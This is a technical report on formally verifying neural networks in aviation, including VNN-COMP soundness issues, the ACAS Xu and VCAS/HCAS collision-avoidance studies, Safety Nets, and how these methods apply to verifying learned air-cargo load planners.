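On the vision transformer benchmark, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT received full marks because nobody found a counterexample. However, it had given ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks, and the vision transformer benchmark's designers warn that their benchmark may not reveal unsound tools. Another entry, SobolBox, reports a property as proved when its samples suggest that no violation exists. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound", yet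 the tool earned full marks on two benchmarks. An applicant should therefore not take a tool's competition score as evidence that its proofs are correct.

Two benchmarks test soundness directly. Manino's logic puzzles have known answers, and SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that its designers hid from the usual search methods. α,β-CROWN gave its one incorrect answer on SoundnessBench. Vibecheck, which came second overall, gave no incorrect answers in the main part of the competition, although its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

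A more dependable remedy is for the verifier to produce evidence that a separate program can check. This is easy for a counterexample, since anyone can run the network on it. To show that no violation exists, the verifier has to write out its reasoning. In the two-hold example, the proof has two branches. In the branch where a is larger, a violation would need a − b > 2.5, but a ≤ 11 and b ≥ 9 give a − b ≤ 2. The other branch is the same with the loads swapped. A checker only has to confirm that the branches cover every case and that the inequalities in each branch contradict each other.

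Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) argue for this approach in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* because verifiers, which developers optimise for speed, are usually too complex to prove correct, while a checker can be small enough to prove correct. The main drawback is the size of the proofs. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) explain in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* that the proof tree grows with the number of case splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons.

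PICID, the tool by Isac and colleagues, writes its proofs in a standard format, and an independent checker that uses exact arithmetic accepted more than 99 percent of them. PICID gave a wrong answer to one problem, and its proof showed which steps could have caused the error. The tool currently handles only ReLU networks. Its proofs do not cover the initial step that turns the network and the property into equations, so an error there could go unnoticed.

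Proof checkers can also be wrong. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports soundness defects in five general-purpose logic solvers and three proof checkers, none of them designed for neural networks. Philipp's answer is to have AI agents write new checkers and to prove these correct by machine, with two separate checkers for most proof formats. The organisers of VNN-COMP hope eventually to require a proof with every "UNSAT" answer.

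Even a correct checker does not solve the rounding problem. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) notes that verifiers still assume an ideal mathematical version of the network. An airline could therefore have a fully checked proof about its load planner and still need separate evidence that the planner running on its computers behaves like the network in the proof.

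## What collision-avoidance networks have shown

Airborne collision avoidance is the best-documented use of formal proofs about neural networks in aerospace. The networks are small, and a table of numbers already specifies the decisions they should make. Researchers can therefore compare a network's output with the intended answer for almost every input, which they can rarely do for other learned planners.

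### From decision tables to networks

Large commercial aircraft must carry TCAS, a warning system that gives pilots advisories to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its intended successor is ACAS X, a family of systems for different aircraft. ACAS Xa, for large aircraft with pilots on board, also gives climb and descent advisories, while ACAS Xu gives turn advisories to remote pilots of uncrewed aircraft. Both are meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

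Engineers work out the advisories in advance by describing an encounter as a Markov decision process. This is the same scheme of states, actions and rewards that reinforcement learning uses, but here the engineers write down the probability of each next state. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain the calculation for two simplified open-source systems, VerticalCAS (VCAS) and HorizontalCAS (HCAS). A computer repeatedly updates

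Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′).

Q(s, a) is the long-run value of issuing advisory a in state s, R is the immediate reward, and T is the probability that state s′ follows one second later. Once the values stop changing, they form the table, and the system issues the advisory with the highest value. The reward penalises near collisions, unnecessary alerts and reversals of direction. The probabilities are simple assumptions. In VCAS, for example, the intruder (the other aircraft) holds its vertical speed with probability 0.5 and accelerates up or down at a fixed rate with probability 0.25 each.

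The ACAS Xu tables originally took up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers reduced them to about 2 gigabytes, still a lot for certified aircraft computers, some of which have only 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to reproduce the tables. Together, the networks need less than 3 megabytes.

Julian and Kochenderfer's networks shrank the VCAS table from 1.22 gigabytes to 103 kilobytes and gave the same advisory as the table 94.9 percent of the time. For HCAS, the networks and the table agreed 97.9 percent of the time. These averages do not show whether the advisories that differ are harmless or cause a collision.

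### The Reluplex study

Katz, Barrett and colleagues, in *Reluplex* (2017), used the SMT solver of that name to look for errors in the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its relative heading and the speeds of the two aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left and right turns (1.5 degrees per second) and strong left and right turns (3 degrees per second). The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. It chooses which network to use based on its previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

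The researchers wrote ten properties that the networks ought to satisfy. The times below are totals for the runs that finished.

| Property | Situation and required output | Networks tested | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 45 | Proved for 41, 4 timed out | 110 h |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 h |
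| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: some turn | 42 | Proved | 8 h |
| 4 | Slower intruder straight ahead and moving away: some turn | 42 | Proved | 3 h |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved | 5 h |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 h |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
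| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 h |
| 9 | Intruder nearby after "weak right": strong left | 1 | Proved | 28 h |
| 10 | Intruder far away, after "strong left": "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 6 h |

Some false results came from a fault in the network, and others from a fault in the property being checked. For property 8, Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown signs of this fault, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. For property 2, they decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable and that the property was wrong. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, so after a turn they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away.

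The study also tested one network's local robustness around five inputs. For three of them, the network's advisory stayed the same under the largest change tested, 0.1. For the other two, it stayed the same at 0.025 but not at 0.05. For one input, the proof took six seconds at 0.01 and four hours at 0.1.

*Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, a set of slides, reports that the original runs took from seconds to days, and that 186 ACAS Xu problems became part of the 2020 verification competition. Tools are now faster, but the properties they check still mean the same thing.

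A network can be proved to satisfy a property and still not keep aircraft safe, as Property 3 shows. It covers cases where the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead, and flying towards the ownship, the aircraft that carries the system. The ownship flies at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more, so they meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the ownship sideways by only about 20 feet. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, a near mid-air collision is unavoidable, even though the network advises a turn, as the property requires.

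### Following the aircraft through an encounter

To find out whether the aircraft stay apart, engineers have to check the closed loop, meaning the network together with the aircraft it steers. Each advisory changes the aircraft's position and therefore the network's next input. Everett points out that this makes verification harder because any looseness in the bounds on one output carries into the next step and accumulates.

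Julian and Kochenderfer divided the possible VCAS encounters into 653,600 cells. They used a verifier to find every advisory the networks could issue in each cell, and the equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft could reach one second later. They repeated this step until the reachable cells included a near mid-air collision or the set of reachable cells stopped changing. If the set stops changing without including a collision, the aircraft stay apart for all future time, provided that the assumptions about their motion hold. Because the method may include cells that the aircraft cannot reach, a failed proof does not mean that the system is unsafe.

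VCAS passed against an intruder in level flight, with the aircraft at least 390 feet apart vertically when they were closest horizontally. That result assumed the pilot responded to each advisory with exactly the expected acceleration. When the researchers let the acceleration vary by 5 feet per second squared in either direction, the guaranteed separation fell to 101 feet. At 6 feet per second squared, the proof failed.

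The proof also failed when the pilot responded three seconds late. Suppose the intruder is slightly above and the network tells the pilot to descend, but the pilot is still following an older advisory to climb. The ownship passes above the intruder, so the network switches to "climb", but the late pilot may start to follow the earlier advisory to descend. Each advisory makes sense for the aircraft's position when it is issued, but the sequence can lead to a collision. The researchers restored the proof by adding a rule outside the network that blocks a second reversal.

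The HCAS proof was more fragile. It showed that the aircraft stayed at least 1,046 feet apart at fixed speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second, with exact turns and an intruder that flew straight. The proof failed when the turn rates varied slightly. Retrained networks tolerated a variation of 0.2 degrees per second but alerted more often. The researchers could not prove safety with position errors of 5 percent, or when both aircraft flew at the same speed.

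Later results on VCAS also depend on how people and aircraft behave. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) gives an example in which a network tells the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, then reverses to an unsafe descent. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) calculates probabilities instead of a yes-or-no answer. It assumes the intruder is equally likely to accelerate up, accelerate down or do neither, so the calculated risk applies only as far as real intruders behave that way.

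### Collisions in the early ACAS Xu prototype

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the 45 ACAS Xu networks prevent collisions at every speed and angle in their operating range. They assumed conditions favorable to the networks: perfect sensors, an intruder that flew straight at a constant speed, and an ownship that followed every advisory exactly and immediately.

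The researchers worked backwards from the collisions. They divided all possible near mid-air collisions into about 1.27 million groups. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, then ran the networks to see which of those positions would have produced the advisory needed to reach that group. They repeated this until no earlier position remained or the aircraft were outside the system's range of about 60,760 feet. If they reached a position outside that range, the networks can steer the aircraft from a safe distance into a collision.

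The method rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running the network, which keeps the number of cases finite. A network of any size or type can then be checked by running it on a list of inputs. However, a proof covers only systems that round their inputs in the same way. A collision found in the rounded system may not occur in the original, so Bak and Tran replayed each candidate without rounding.

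The analysis found real counterexamples within a minute. In one, a slow ownship started turning as soon as a fast intruder came into range, but could not get clear in time. In another, the ownship was already moving away from the path of an intruder behind it, but the networks turned it back into that path, causing a collision that would not have happened without the system.

A third collision followed a sudden switch from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, which happened as the direction to the intruder passed from −180 to +180 degrees. These are the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision. A local robustness check could easily miss the problem, because a perturbation set of numbers close to −180 does not include +180.

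When the researchers restricted the ownship to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe in about 32 minutes. They found a collision at 964 feet per second, just below that range. Under these ideal assumptions, the networks are therefore usable only within a much narrower operational design domain than their designers intended.

Bak and Tran also ran random simulations in batches of 1.5 million, the number an earlier study had used to evaluate the networks. With both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch contained about 17 collisions on average. With a changing vertical separation, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none. The simulations also missed collisions at the most extreme speeds. In 150 million same-altitude runs, no colliding ownship flew faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision at 882.

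### Ten scenarios, all safe

Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, reached a more favourable result with five of the same 45 networks. They defined ten encounters at equal altitude, including a head-on approach and intruders closing from the side and from behind. The ownship's starting position could vary by 5,000 feet in one direction and 200 feet in the other. Two verification tools, nnenum and NNV, each proved all ten encounters safe.

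This is consistent with Bak and Tran's findings. Each encounter covers one combination of speeds and headings with some uncertainty in position, and Manzanas Lopez and colleagues did not intend the ten encounters to cover the whole range. They also adjusted the advisory every two seconds, while Bak and Tran adjusted it every second. A certification authority that saw only the ten proofs could easily conclude too much from them.

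On average, nnenum took 172 seconds per encounter and NNV about 39 hours, mainly because they divide the starting positions and calculate the aircraft's motion differently. The tools also disagreed about some advisories in two encounters. In simulations of the intruder catching up from behind, their predicted positions for the ownship differed by 243 feet on average in one direction, and by as much as 1,100 feet. Small differences in the calculation can change an advisory, and one changed advisory sends the aircraft along a different path. Applicants therefore have to justify the model of the aircraft as carefully as they justify the verifier.

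*ACAS Xu Benchmarks* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) has since added more closed-loop problems, with simulation code for a simple aircraft model and an F-16 fighter.

### Storing the network's mistakes

Another approach is to accept that the network will make errors and store the correct answers for those cases. Damour, de Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, combined ACAS Xu networks with an extract from the original table. A small program checks whether the current encounter lies in a region where the network may be wrong. If so, the system uses the table; otherwise it uses the network.

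To find those regions, the study divided the encounters into 304,000 boxes whose corners were grid points of the table. Verifiers then checked whether every advisory the network could give in a box was consistent with the table's. Every box without a proof went into the stored extract. The guarantee covers the continuous space inside each box, but where the corners have different advisories, the network may give any of them. The study covered only aircraft at the same altitude with fixed speeds of 438 and 414 feet per second.

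Christensen, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center applied the idea to HCAS and VCAS in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026). They ran the networks on every grid point of the tables and stored each point where the advisory was wrong. They call a network together with its stored exceptions a Safety Net. They published their code and trained networks.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
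| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points checked | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Share that the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both systems fit into 512 megabytes and need less than a tenth of a millisecond per decision on a desktop computer, while ACAS X updates its advisory once a second. The VCAS networks leave about 800,000 exceptions, which take up almost all the memory. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact file format would reduce the VCAS total to about 20 MiB.

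The saving is smaller than it first appears because the researchers compare their systems with a 4 GiB table for ACAS X, which is much more complex than HCAS or VCAS. Compared with the table sizes that Julian and Kochenderfer reported, the HCAS Safety Net is about eight times smaller and the VCAS Safety Net is between five and six times smaller.

A plain list would do better on these two systems. A Safety Net outputs only the best advisory, so a list with one byte per grid point would hold the same answers in about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS. The argument for a neural network is stronger at full scale, where the researchers estimate 1.2 billion grid points for just one part of ACAS Xu, but they have not built a Safety Net of that size.

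### Correct against the table

Christensen and colleagues describe the output as "100% correct" across the discretised input space, which is true at the grid points. In service, the system rounds each encounter to the nearest grid point and uses the advisory stored or computed for that point. The HCAS grid has steps of nine degrees in the direction to the intruder. At a distance of 5,000 feet, a rounding error of half a step puts the intruder about 390 feet from its true position, which is not much less than the 500-foot threshold for a near mid-air collision. The original table-based systems interpolate between grid points instead. Damour and colleagues' boxes give a stronger guarantee between grid points, although for a narrower set of encounters.

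The researchers also match Safety Nets to EASA's objectives for learning assurance. The match is strongest for requirements-based verification (LM-10 and IMP-11). If the requirement is to reproduce the table at every grid point, they have tested it completely. They also argue that the generalisation gap in LM-04 is exactly zero, because they tested every grid point. They train and test on the same data, which would normally invalidate the test but is reasonable for a network that only has to memorise a known table.

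Their case is weaker for stability (LM-12) and robustness (LM-13). Running the network once on each grid point does not show what happens when a noisy sensor moves the input back and forth between two points with opposite advisories. Julian and Kochenderfer's failed proof with a 5 percent position error suggests that this matters. EASA's Proposed Issue 03 splits the generalisation objective in two. The researchers say that Safety Nets meet the part that applies after training, but that theoretical bounds remain too loose to meet the earlier part for large networks.

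A network that copies the table perfectly also copies its errors. If the table turns one aircraft into the path of another, as the early ACAS Xu networks did, a Safety Net will do the same. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* notes that earlier research found the original ACAS X proposal unsafe. The tables for HCAS and VCAS also leave out much of what happens in real airspace. HCAS assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, but the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds from zero to about 1,013. VCAS covers vertical speeds only up to 6,000 feet per minute, while the ACAS Xa standard goes up to 10,000.

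An applicant therefore needs separate evidence that the table is safe, such as closed-loop proofs, simulations and flight tests. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft assurance case, a structured safety argument, for the ACAS Xu hybrid.

### What carries over to cargo planning

Safety Nets depend on a complete table of correct answers and a small number of inputs. A freighter load planner has neither. If an airline loads 26 main-deck pallets, each weighing between 0.3 and 6.8 tonnes, and rounds each weight to the nearest 50 kilograms, there are more than 10²⁹ possible loads, even if the order of the pallets does not matter. That is too many for any computer to test or store, and it leaves out destinations, fuel and dangerous goods.

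Engineers can still compare a network with a mixed-integer program on a sample of loads, but they should not demand exact agreement, since different plans may be equally safe. A complete table might be feasible for a small cargo decision with three or four inputs, but then the airline could use the table instead of the network.

The closed-loop findings apply better to load planning. When a planner places pallets one at a time, each placement also affects its next input, so a series of individually reasonable placements can leave no safe position for the last pallet. Bak and Tran's speed limits correspond to the limits of a load planner's operational design domain (ODD).

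Cargo plans are also easier to check in advance than collision-avoidance maneuvers. An airline can calculate the balance of a proposed load before loading begins, but whether a turn prevents a collision depends on what the other aircraft does next.

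## Checking planners that make many linked decisions

A learned planner is harder to verify than a network that labels images or gives a single advisory. Because it chooses between separate options, a tiny change in the input can produce a very different plan. The plan has to satisfy limits on the whole load as well as on each pallet, and every placement takes up a position that a later pallet may need. The number of ULDs varies from flight to flight, while most verifiers are built for inputs of a fixed size. Most flights also have many good plans, so engineers cannot check the output against a single right answer.

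### Properties that suit a planner

Requiring the plan to stay the same when the input changes slightly would reject good planners and can be dangerous. Suppose an aircraft has 10 tonnes of payload left and the airline can choose among three pallets. Pallet A weighs 6 tonnes and earns €9,000, while B and C weigh 5 tonnes and earn €7,000 each. The best choice is B and C. But if B weighs 5.1 tonnes, B and C together are too heavy, and the best choice is A alone. A planner that kept its plan after this 2 percent change would overload the aircraft.

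Better properties describe what every acceptable plan has in common.

| Property | What engineers would check for a load planner |
|---|---|
| Feasibility | For all weights in the perturbation set, the plan meets every weight, balance and separation limit |
| Bounded loss | The plan earns at most a stated percentage less than the best possible plan |
| No unsafe state reachable | No sequence of placements tips the aircraft onto its tail during loading |
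| No deadlock | The planner never has ULDs left to place but no permitted position for them |
| Progress | The planner finishes, and does not swap the same two pallets forever |

The last three properties concern a sequence of decisions, and engineers can write them in temporal logic. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, explain its main operators, which include □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually". A loading requirement could then be

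□ (the aircraft cannot tip) ∧ ◇ (every ULD has a position).

The second half is necessary because a planner that loads nothing satisfies the first half. A variant called signal temporal logic adds numerical thresholds and time limits, such as requiring a finished plan within 30 minutes. It also measures by how much a run meets or misses the requirement.

### Worst-case losses of networks that imitate a solver

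Researchers have proved bounded-loss properties mainly for optimisation proxies, networks that imitate an optimisation program. The best-studied proxies plan power grids to meet demand at the lowest cost, as in the VNN-COMP benchmark.

Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, used mixed-integer programs to calculate the worst cases for such networks: the largest violation of a limit, the largest distance from the best decision and the largest extra cost. The proved worst cases were up to ten times as large as those found by conventional methods. They lay at the edges of the range of training inputs, and they shrank when the network was trained on a wider range than it would face in use. An airline whose ODD ends at a payload of 93 tonnes could therefore include somewhat heavier simulated loads in the training data.

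The worst-case extra cost is

max over x of [c(x, f(x)) − Φ(x)],

where x is the problem, f(x) the network's plan, c its cost and Φ(x) the cost of the best plan. This is hard to calculate because Φ(x) is itself the answer to an optimisation problem. Earlier work placed one optimisation problem inside another and merged the two with a technique that does not work when the inner problem involves choices between whole items, such as pallets.

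Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies*, found a simpler form:

max over x and y of [c(x, f(x)) − c(x, y)], where y is any plan that satisfies the limits for x.

The answer is the same, because the difference is largest when y is the cheapest permitted plan. The researchers applied this to power grids and to the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable selection of items within a weight limit. Choosing among pallets A, B and C is a small knapsack problem. Their proxies include a repair step that turns the network's raw output into a permitted plan, and the verifier has to represent this step too. For a planner such as AI2STOW, whose plans depend heavily on the correction after the network, the verifier would also have to represent that correction.

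*Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2025) argues that rejecting a proxy for its worst case is too pessimistic when such cases are rare, and that finding the worst case takes a lot of computation. A proxy's plans can cost less than 1 percent more than the best plan on average but more than 100 percent more in the worst case, even on inputs like those in training.

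Another approach is to certify each answer. One network predicts a plan, and a second predicts a solution to the dual problem, which gives a lower limit on the cost of any plan. If the plan's cost is close enough to that limit, the system uses the plan. Otherwise, it calls a conventional solver. On a large model of the European power grid, this was up to 925 times faster than a parallel solver alone with a guaranteed loss of at most 1 percent, and more than 1,000 times faster with a tolerance of 2 percent.

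These certificates would be less useful if pallets had to be loaded whole. For A, B and C, the corresponding limit on revenue assumes that the airline can load part of a pallet, so the limit is €14,600, from A and four fifths of B. The best choice of whole pallets earns €14,000, about 4 percent less, so a system with a 2 percent tolerance would call the solver even if the network had already found it.

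A bound on lost revenue also does not limit danger, since a plan that earns half as much as it could may still be safe. Chen and Klamkin and their colleagues assume that the repair step always produces a permitted plan, so the plan's safety depends on whether the step does so and whether it includes every necessary limit. Of the worst cases that Venzke and colleagues calculated, the largest violation of a limit is the most relevant to safety.

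### Test problems with a known best answer

Engineers can look for bad answers without a verifier, but they need a good answer to compare them with. For large problems, a solver may take hours to find one. Geisler and colleagues avoided this delay in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2022) by changing a solved problem in ways that let them determine the new answer without running the solver again.

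One of their examples is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Suppose the best trip goes directly from P to Q, and the tester adds a new city Z. The detour through Z adds

d(P, Z) + d(Z, Q) − d(P, Q)

to the trip, where d is the distance between two cities. If no other pair of cities has a smaller detour through Z, the best new trip is the old one with Z between P and Q. Any other trip would be at least as long, because removing Z from it leaves a trip through the old cities, which cannot be shorter than the old best, and putting Z back adds at least the smallest detour. The tester can therefore search for the city that most confuses the network and still know the right answer.

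Geisler and colleagues made similar changes to logic puzzles. The learned solvers they tested handled small changes of either kind poorly, and they concluded that the usual test sets make such solvers look better than they are. They also showed that a sufficiently capable network can become robust on these problems without losing accuracy, so the errors were avoidable.

The same idea works for packing. If B and C are the best choice, they remain the best choice when the value of B rises or the value of A falls. An airline could generate thousands of such cases from flights that a solver has already planned. A planner that switches to a worse load in any of these cases has a fault, but passing them all would not prove that it has none.

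### A scheduler built from a graph network

A graph neural network can accept inputs of different sizes. It represents a problem as points joined by lines, combines information from connected points, and applies the same small scoring network to every point. A load planner could represent each ULD and position as a point and use the same parameters for 12 pallets as for 26.

*Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers* (Wu, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) verifies Decima, a graph neural network that decides what a cluster of computers should work on next. Each job consists of stages, and some stages cannot start until others finish. Decima scores the stages that are ready and picks the one with the highest score.

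To verify the network, the researchers had to unroll it into ordinary layers for each set of jobs. The unrolled network had 140 layers and typically about 5,800 non-linear units for five jobs or 11,000 for ten. Because each set of jobs produces a different unrolled network, each proof covers only one set, allowing for some uncertainty in that set's figures.

The main property was strategy-proofness, which means users cannot get their jobs done sooner by lying about them. In the tests, a user could overstate a job's total duration and number of tasks by up to 20 times. The property allowed Decima to change its decision in response, as long as it did not pick that user's job next. Air cargo has a similar problem. Shippers often book arbitrary volumes, and a booking policy that rewarded exaggeration would encourage more of it.

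Ordinary bounds become very loose over 140 layers, so the researchers' tool, vegas, also works backwards from the bad outcome. In a small example, the bad outcome would require one unit to have a value of −1.5 or less, but the permitted inputs keep it between −0.1 and 1. The tool can therefore rule out the bad outcome without splitting the problem into cases.

Wu and colleagues chose 298 difficult problems, in which Decima's scores for two jobs were close. Forward bounds and an exact solver settled 233 of them within an hour each, and adding the backward steps raised this to 275. Most of the 275 results were proofs, but about 20 were counterexamples, so Decima is not always strategy-proof. The backward steps mattered even more without the exact solver. In a version of the test with exaggeration of up to eight times, forward bounds alone settled none of the 298 problems, while the combined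 method settled 119.

The researchers then checked five decisions in a row, because a lie that has no effect on the next decision may still benefit the liar in a later one. The tool follows every sequence of decisions that the permitted inputs could produce. A rough version that simplified the states ran faster but also followed impossible sequences. In one case it followed 203 sequences when only two were possible. On the 30 starting points where the two versions differed, the exact version proved the property for 22 and found counterexamples for the other eight. The rough version proved it for 19 and could not produce counterexamples.

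Placing 26 pallets one at a time takes 26 decisions, so five decisions cover less than a fifth of the task. The exact version averaged about 19 minutes per starting point when it reused the parts of the problem that stay the same from one decision to the next. Without that reuse, it averaged about an hour and ran out of time on 15 of 55 starting points.

### Robots that passed their tests

*Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) shows more clearly how much ordinary testing can miss. The team trained 780 networks to steer a small wheeled robot to a target without a map. Each network had nine inputs and two layers of 16 ReLUs, and chose whether to go forward, left or right. All of them succeeded at least 96 percent of the time in training.

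The researchers used the Marabou verifier to look for two kinds of failure. In the first, the robot drives into an obstacle although it could have turned away. In the second, it turns on the spot forever. Of the 780 networks, 752 could cause a collision and 778 could fail in at least one of the two ways. They reproduced some of the failures on a real robot.

These figures are consistent with the high success rates because the verifier considers every combination of sensor readings within the stated limits, however rare, and a network fails if even one leads to a collision. The result does not measure how often the robot would encounter that combination. A faster search that follows the network's gradients found 1,421 collision faults, while the verifier found 2,126.

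To check several decisions in a row, the researchers had to describe how each action changes the next input, which is difficult without a map. They used a robot that turns by 30 degrees, which is also the angle between adjacent distance sensors. After a turn, six of the seven readings shift by one sensor and only one is new. Describing the change is much easier for a load planner, because the next input is the previous one with one more pallet.

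Checks of one decision usually took seconds, checks of two took minutes and checks of 12 took hours. About a tenth of the checks hit the 12-hour limit, and all of those involved 12 decisions.

Further training could also bring back a fault. The researchers trained 52 families of networks with each of three methods and compared earlier and later versions within each family. With a form of deep Q-learning, the general approach behind RL-Cargo, they found 21 cases in which a network that had avoided endless turning stopped avoiding it after more training. They found ten such cases with the second method and one with the third. This is a practical reason to recheck every retrained version of a planner, even if it scores better.

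### Proofs for any number of decisions

Checking 12 decisions, as Amir and colleagues did, requires 12 linked copies of the network. Reachability analysis, which Julian and Kochenderfer used for VCAS and HCAS, needs only one copy at a time, but its overestimate of the reachable states accumulates from step to step. Marzari and colleagues note that limiting this error requires splitting the set of possible states into many pieces.

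Predicate abstraction is better suited to planning problems with separate actions and whole-number quantities. It groups states that have the same answers to a list of yes-or-no questions, called predicates, such as "Is there more weight in the rear half than in the front half?" A solver checks whether the network could take an action that leads from some state in one group to some state in another. If no chain of such steps connects the starting states to an unsafe group, the network's policy is safe for any number of decisions.

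A chain between groups may be impossible in practice, because the policy might reach one state in a group while the next step starts from another state where the policy would act differently. The tool then adds a question that separates the two states, such as "Are there more than three pallets in the rear?", and tries again.

Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann first applied this method to neural policies in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2022), choosing the questions by hand. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes this as an important limitation, along with the need for the network's parameters and a formal model of the task. A formal model is fairly easy to write for loading, because placing a pallet adds a known weight at a known position. The parameters could be harder to get if an airline buys its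 planner from a supplier.

Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann automated the choice of questions (*Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, 2023). They tested 27 policies, each with two layers of 16, 32 or 64 ReLUs, and allowed 12 hours for each. In the blocks task, a policy stacks blocks and must not leave too many on the table. In the puzzle, it slides numbered tiles and must avoid certain arrangements. In the transport task, a truck delivers packages and must cross a bridge with a load limit.

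| Task | Policies | Proved safe | Shown to be unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 blocks | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 blocks | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 8-tile puzzle | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Transport | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

No general-purpose method in the comparison proved any policy safe. The new tool did prove some safe, but its running time grew quickly with the size of the task. For one type of policy with the smallest network, the proof took 9 seconds with four blocks, about 4 minutes with six and 8 hours with eight. A freighter with 26 pallets is far beyond this range.

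The transport task is the closest to cargo planning, and all three of its policies were unsafe. For each policy, the tool took about a minute or less to find a violation that a single action could cause from a permitted starting state. Finding a fault one step away is much easier than proving that no fault exists at any distance.

In *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026) present a later version that calculates bounds on the probability of reaching an unsafe state. They changed the tasks so that actions could fail at random. The tool completed its analysis for 16 of 32 policies. For one policy with four blocks, it showed that the worst-case probability of reaching an unsafe state was between 0.17 and 0.19.

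For the four transport policies, where a truck could drop a package if it loaded more than one, the tool ran out of time or memory after narrowing the probability only to between 0.1 and 1. Even its completed analyses are too coarse for aviation. The tool normally stops once the interval is no more than five percentage points wide, so it cannot distinguish a policy that fails in one run out of 25 from one that never fails.

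These policies always choose the same action in the same state. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) covers policies that choose at random. For each group of states, its method calculates the lowest and highest probability the policy gives each action. It then combines these ranges over a fixed number of steps, so its guarantee covers only those steps.

### Guarantees about total reward

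Another group of methods computes a lower bound on the total reward a policy will earn when its observations are wrong. At each step the policy observes s + δ, where s is the true state and δ is an error of limited size, but what happens next depends on s. This describes misdeclared cargo well, because the planner uses the declared weight while the aircraft carries the actual weight.

The methods rely on randomised smoothing, so the guarantee applies to a policy that acts on observations with noise deliberately added. *CROP* (2021) provides limits on the average total reward and on a chosen percentile of it, as well as an absolute limit. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also certifies the average. It explains that the mathematics for a single decision does not carry over directly to a sequence because the error at one step may depend on earlier observations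 and actions, so the combined noise no longer has a simple form. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) replaces the average with an exponential utility, which can give bad outcomes extra weight.

A guaranteed minimum for the average reward is weak evidence of safety. If a load planner earns 1 point for each flight within limits and 0 for any other, a guaranteed average of 0.97 allows three flights in every hundred to be outside their limits. A guaranteed minimum for the total reward of every sequence can be much more useful. If the penalty for breaking a safety limit is so large that no sequence with a violation could reach that minimum, the guarantee rules out violations. This works only if the reward includes every safety limit. A planner's reward usually focuses on revenue and delays, so engineers may need to write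 a separate reward for verification.

### The Airlift Challenge

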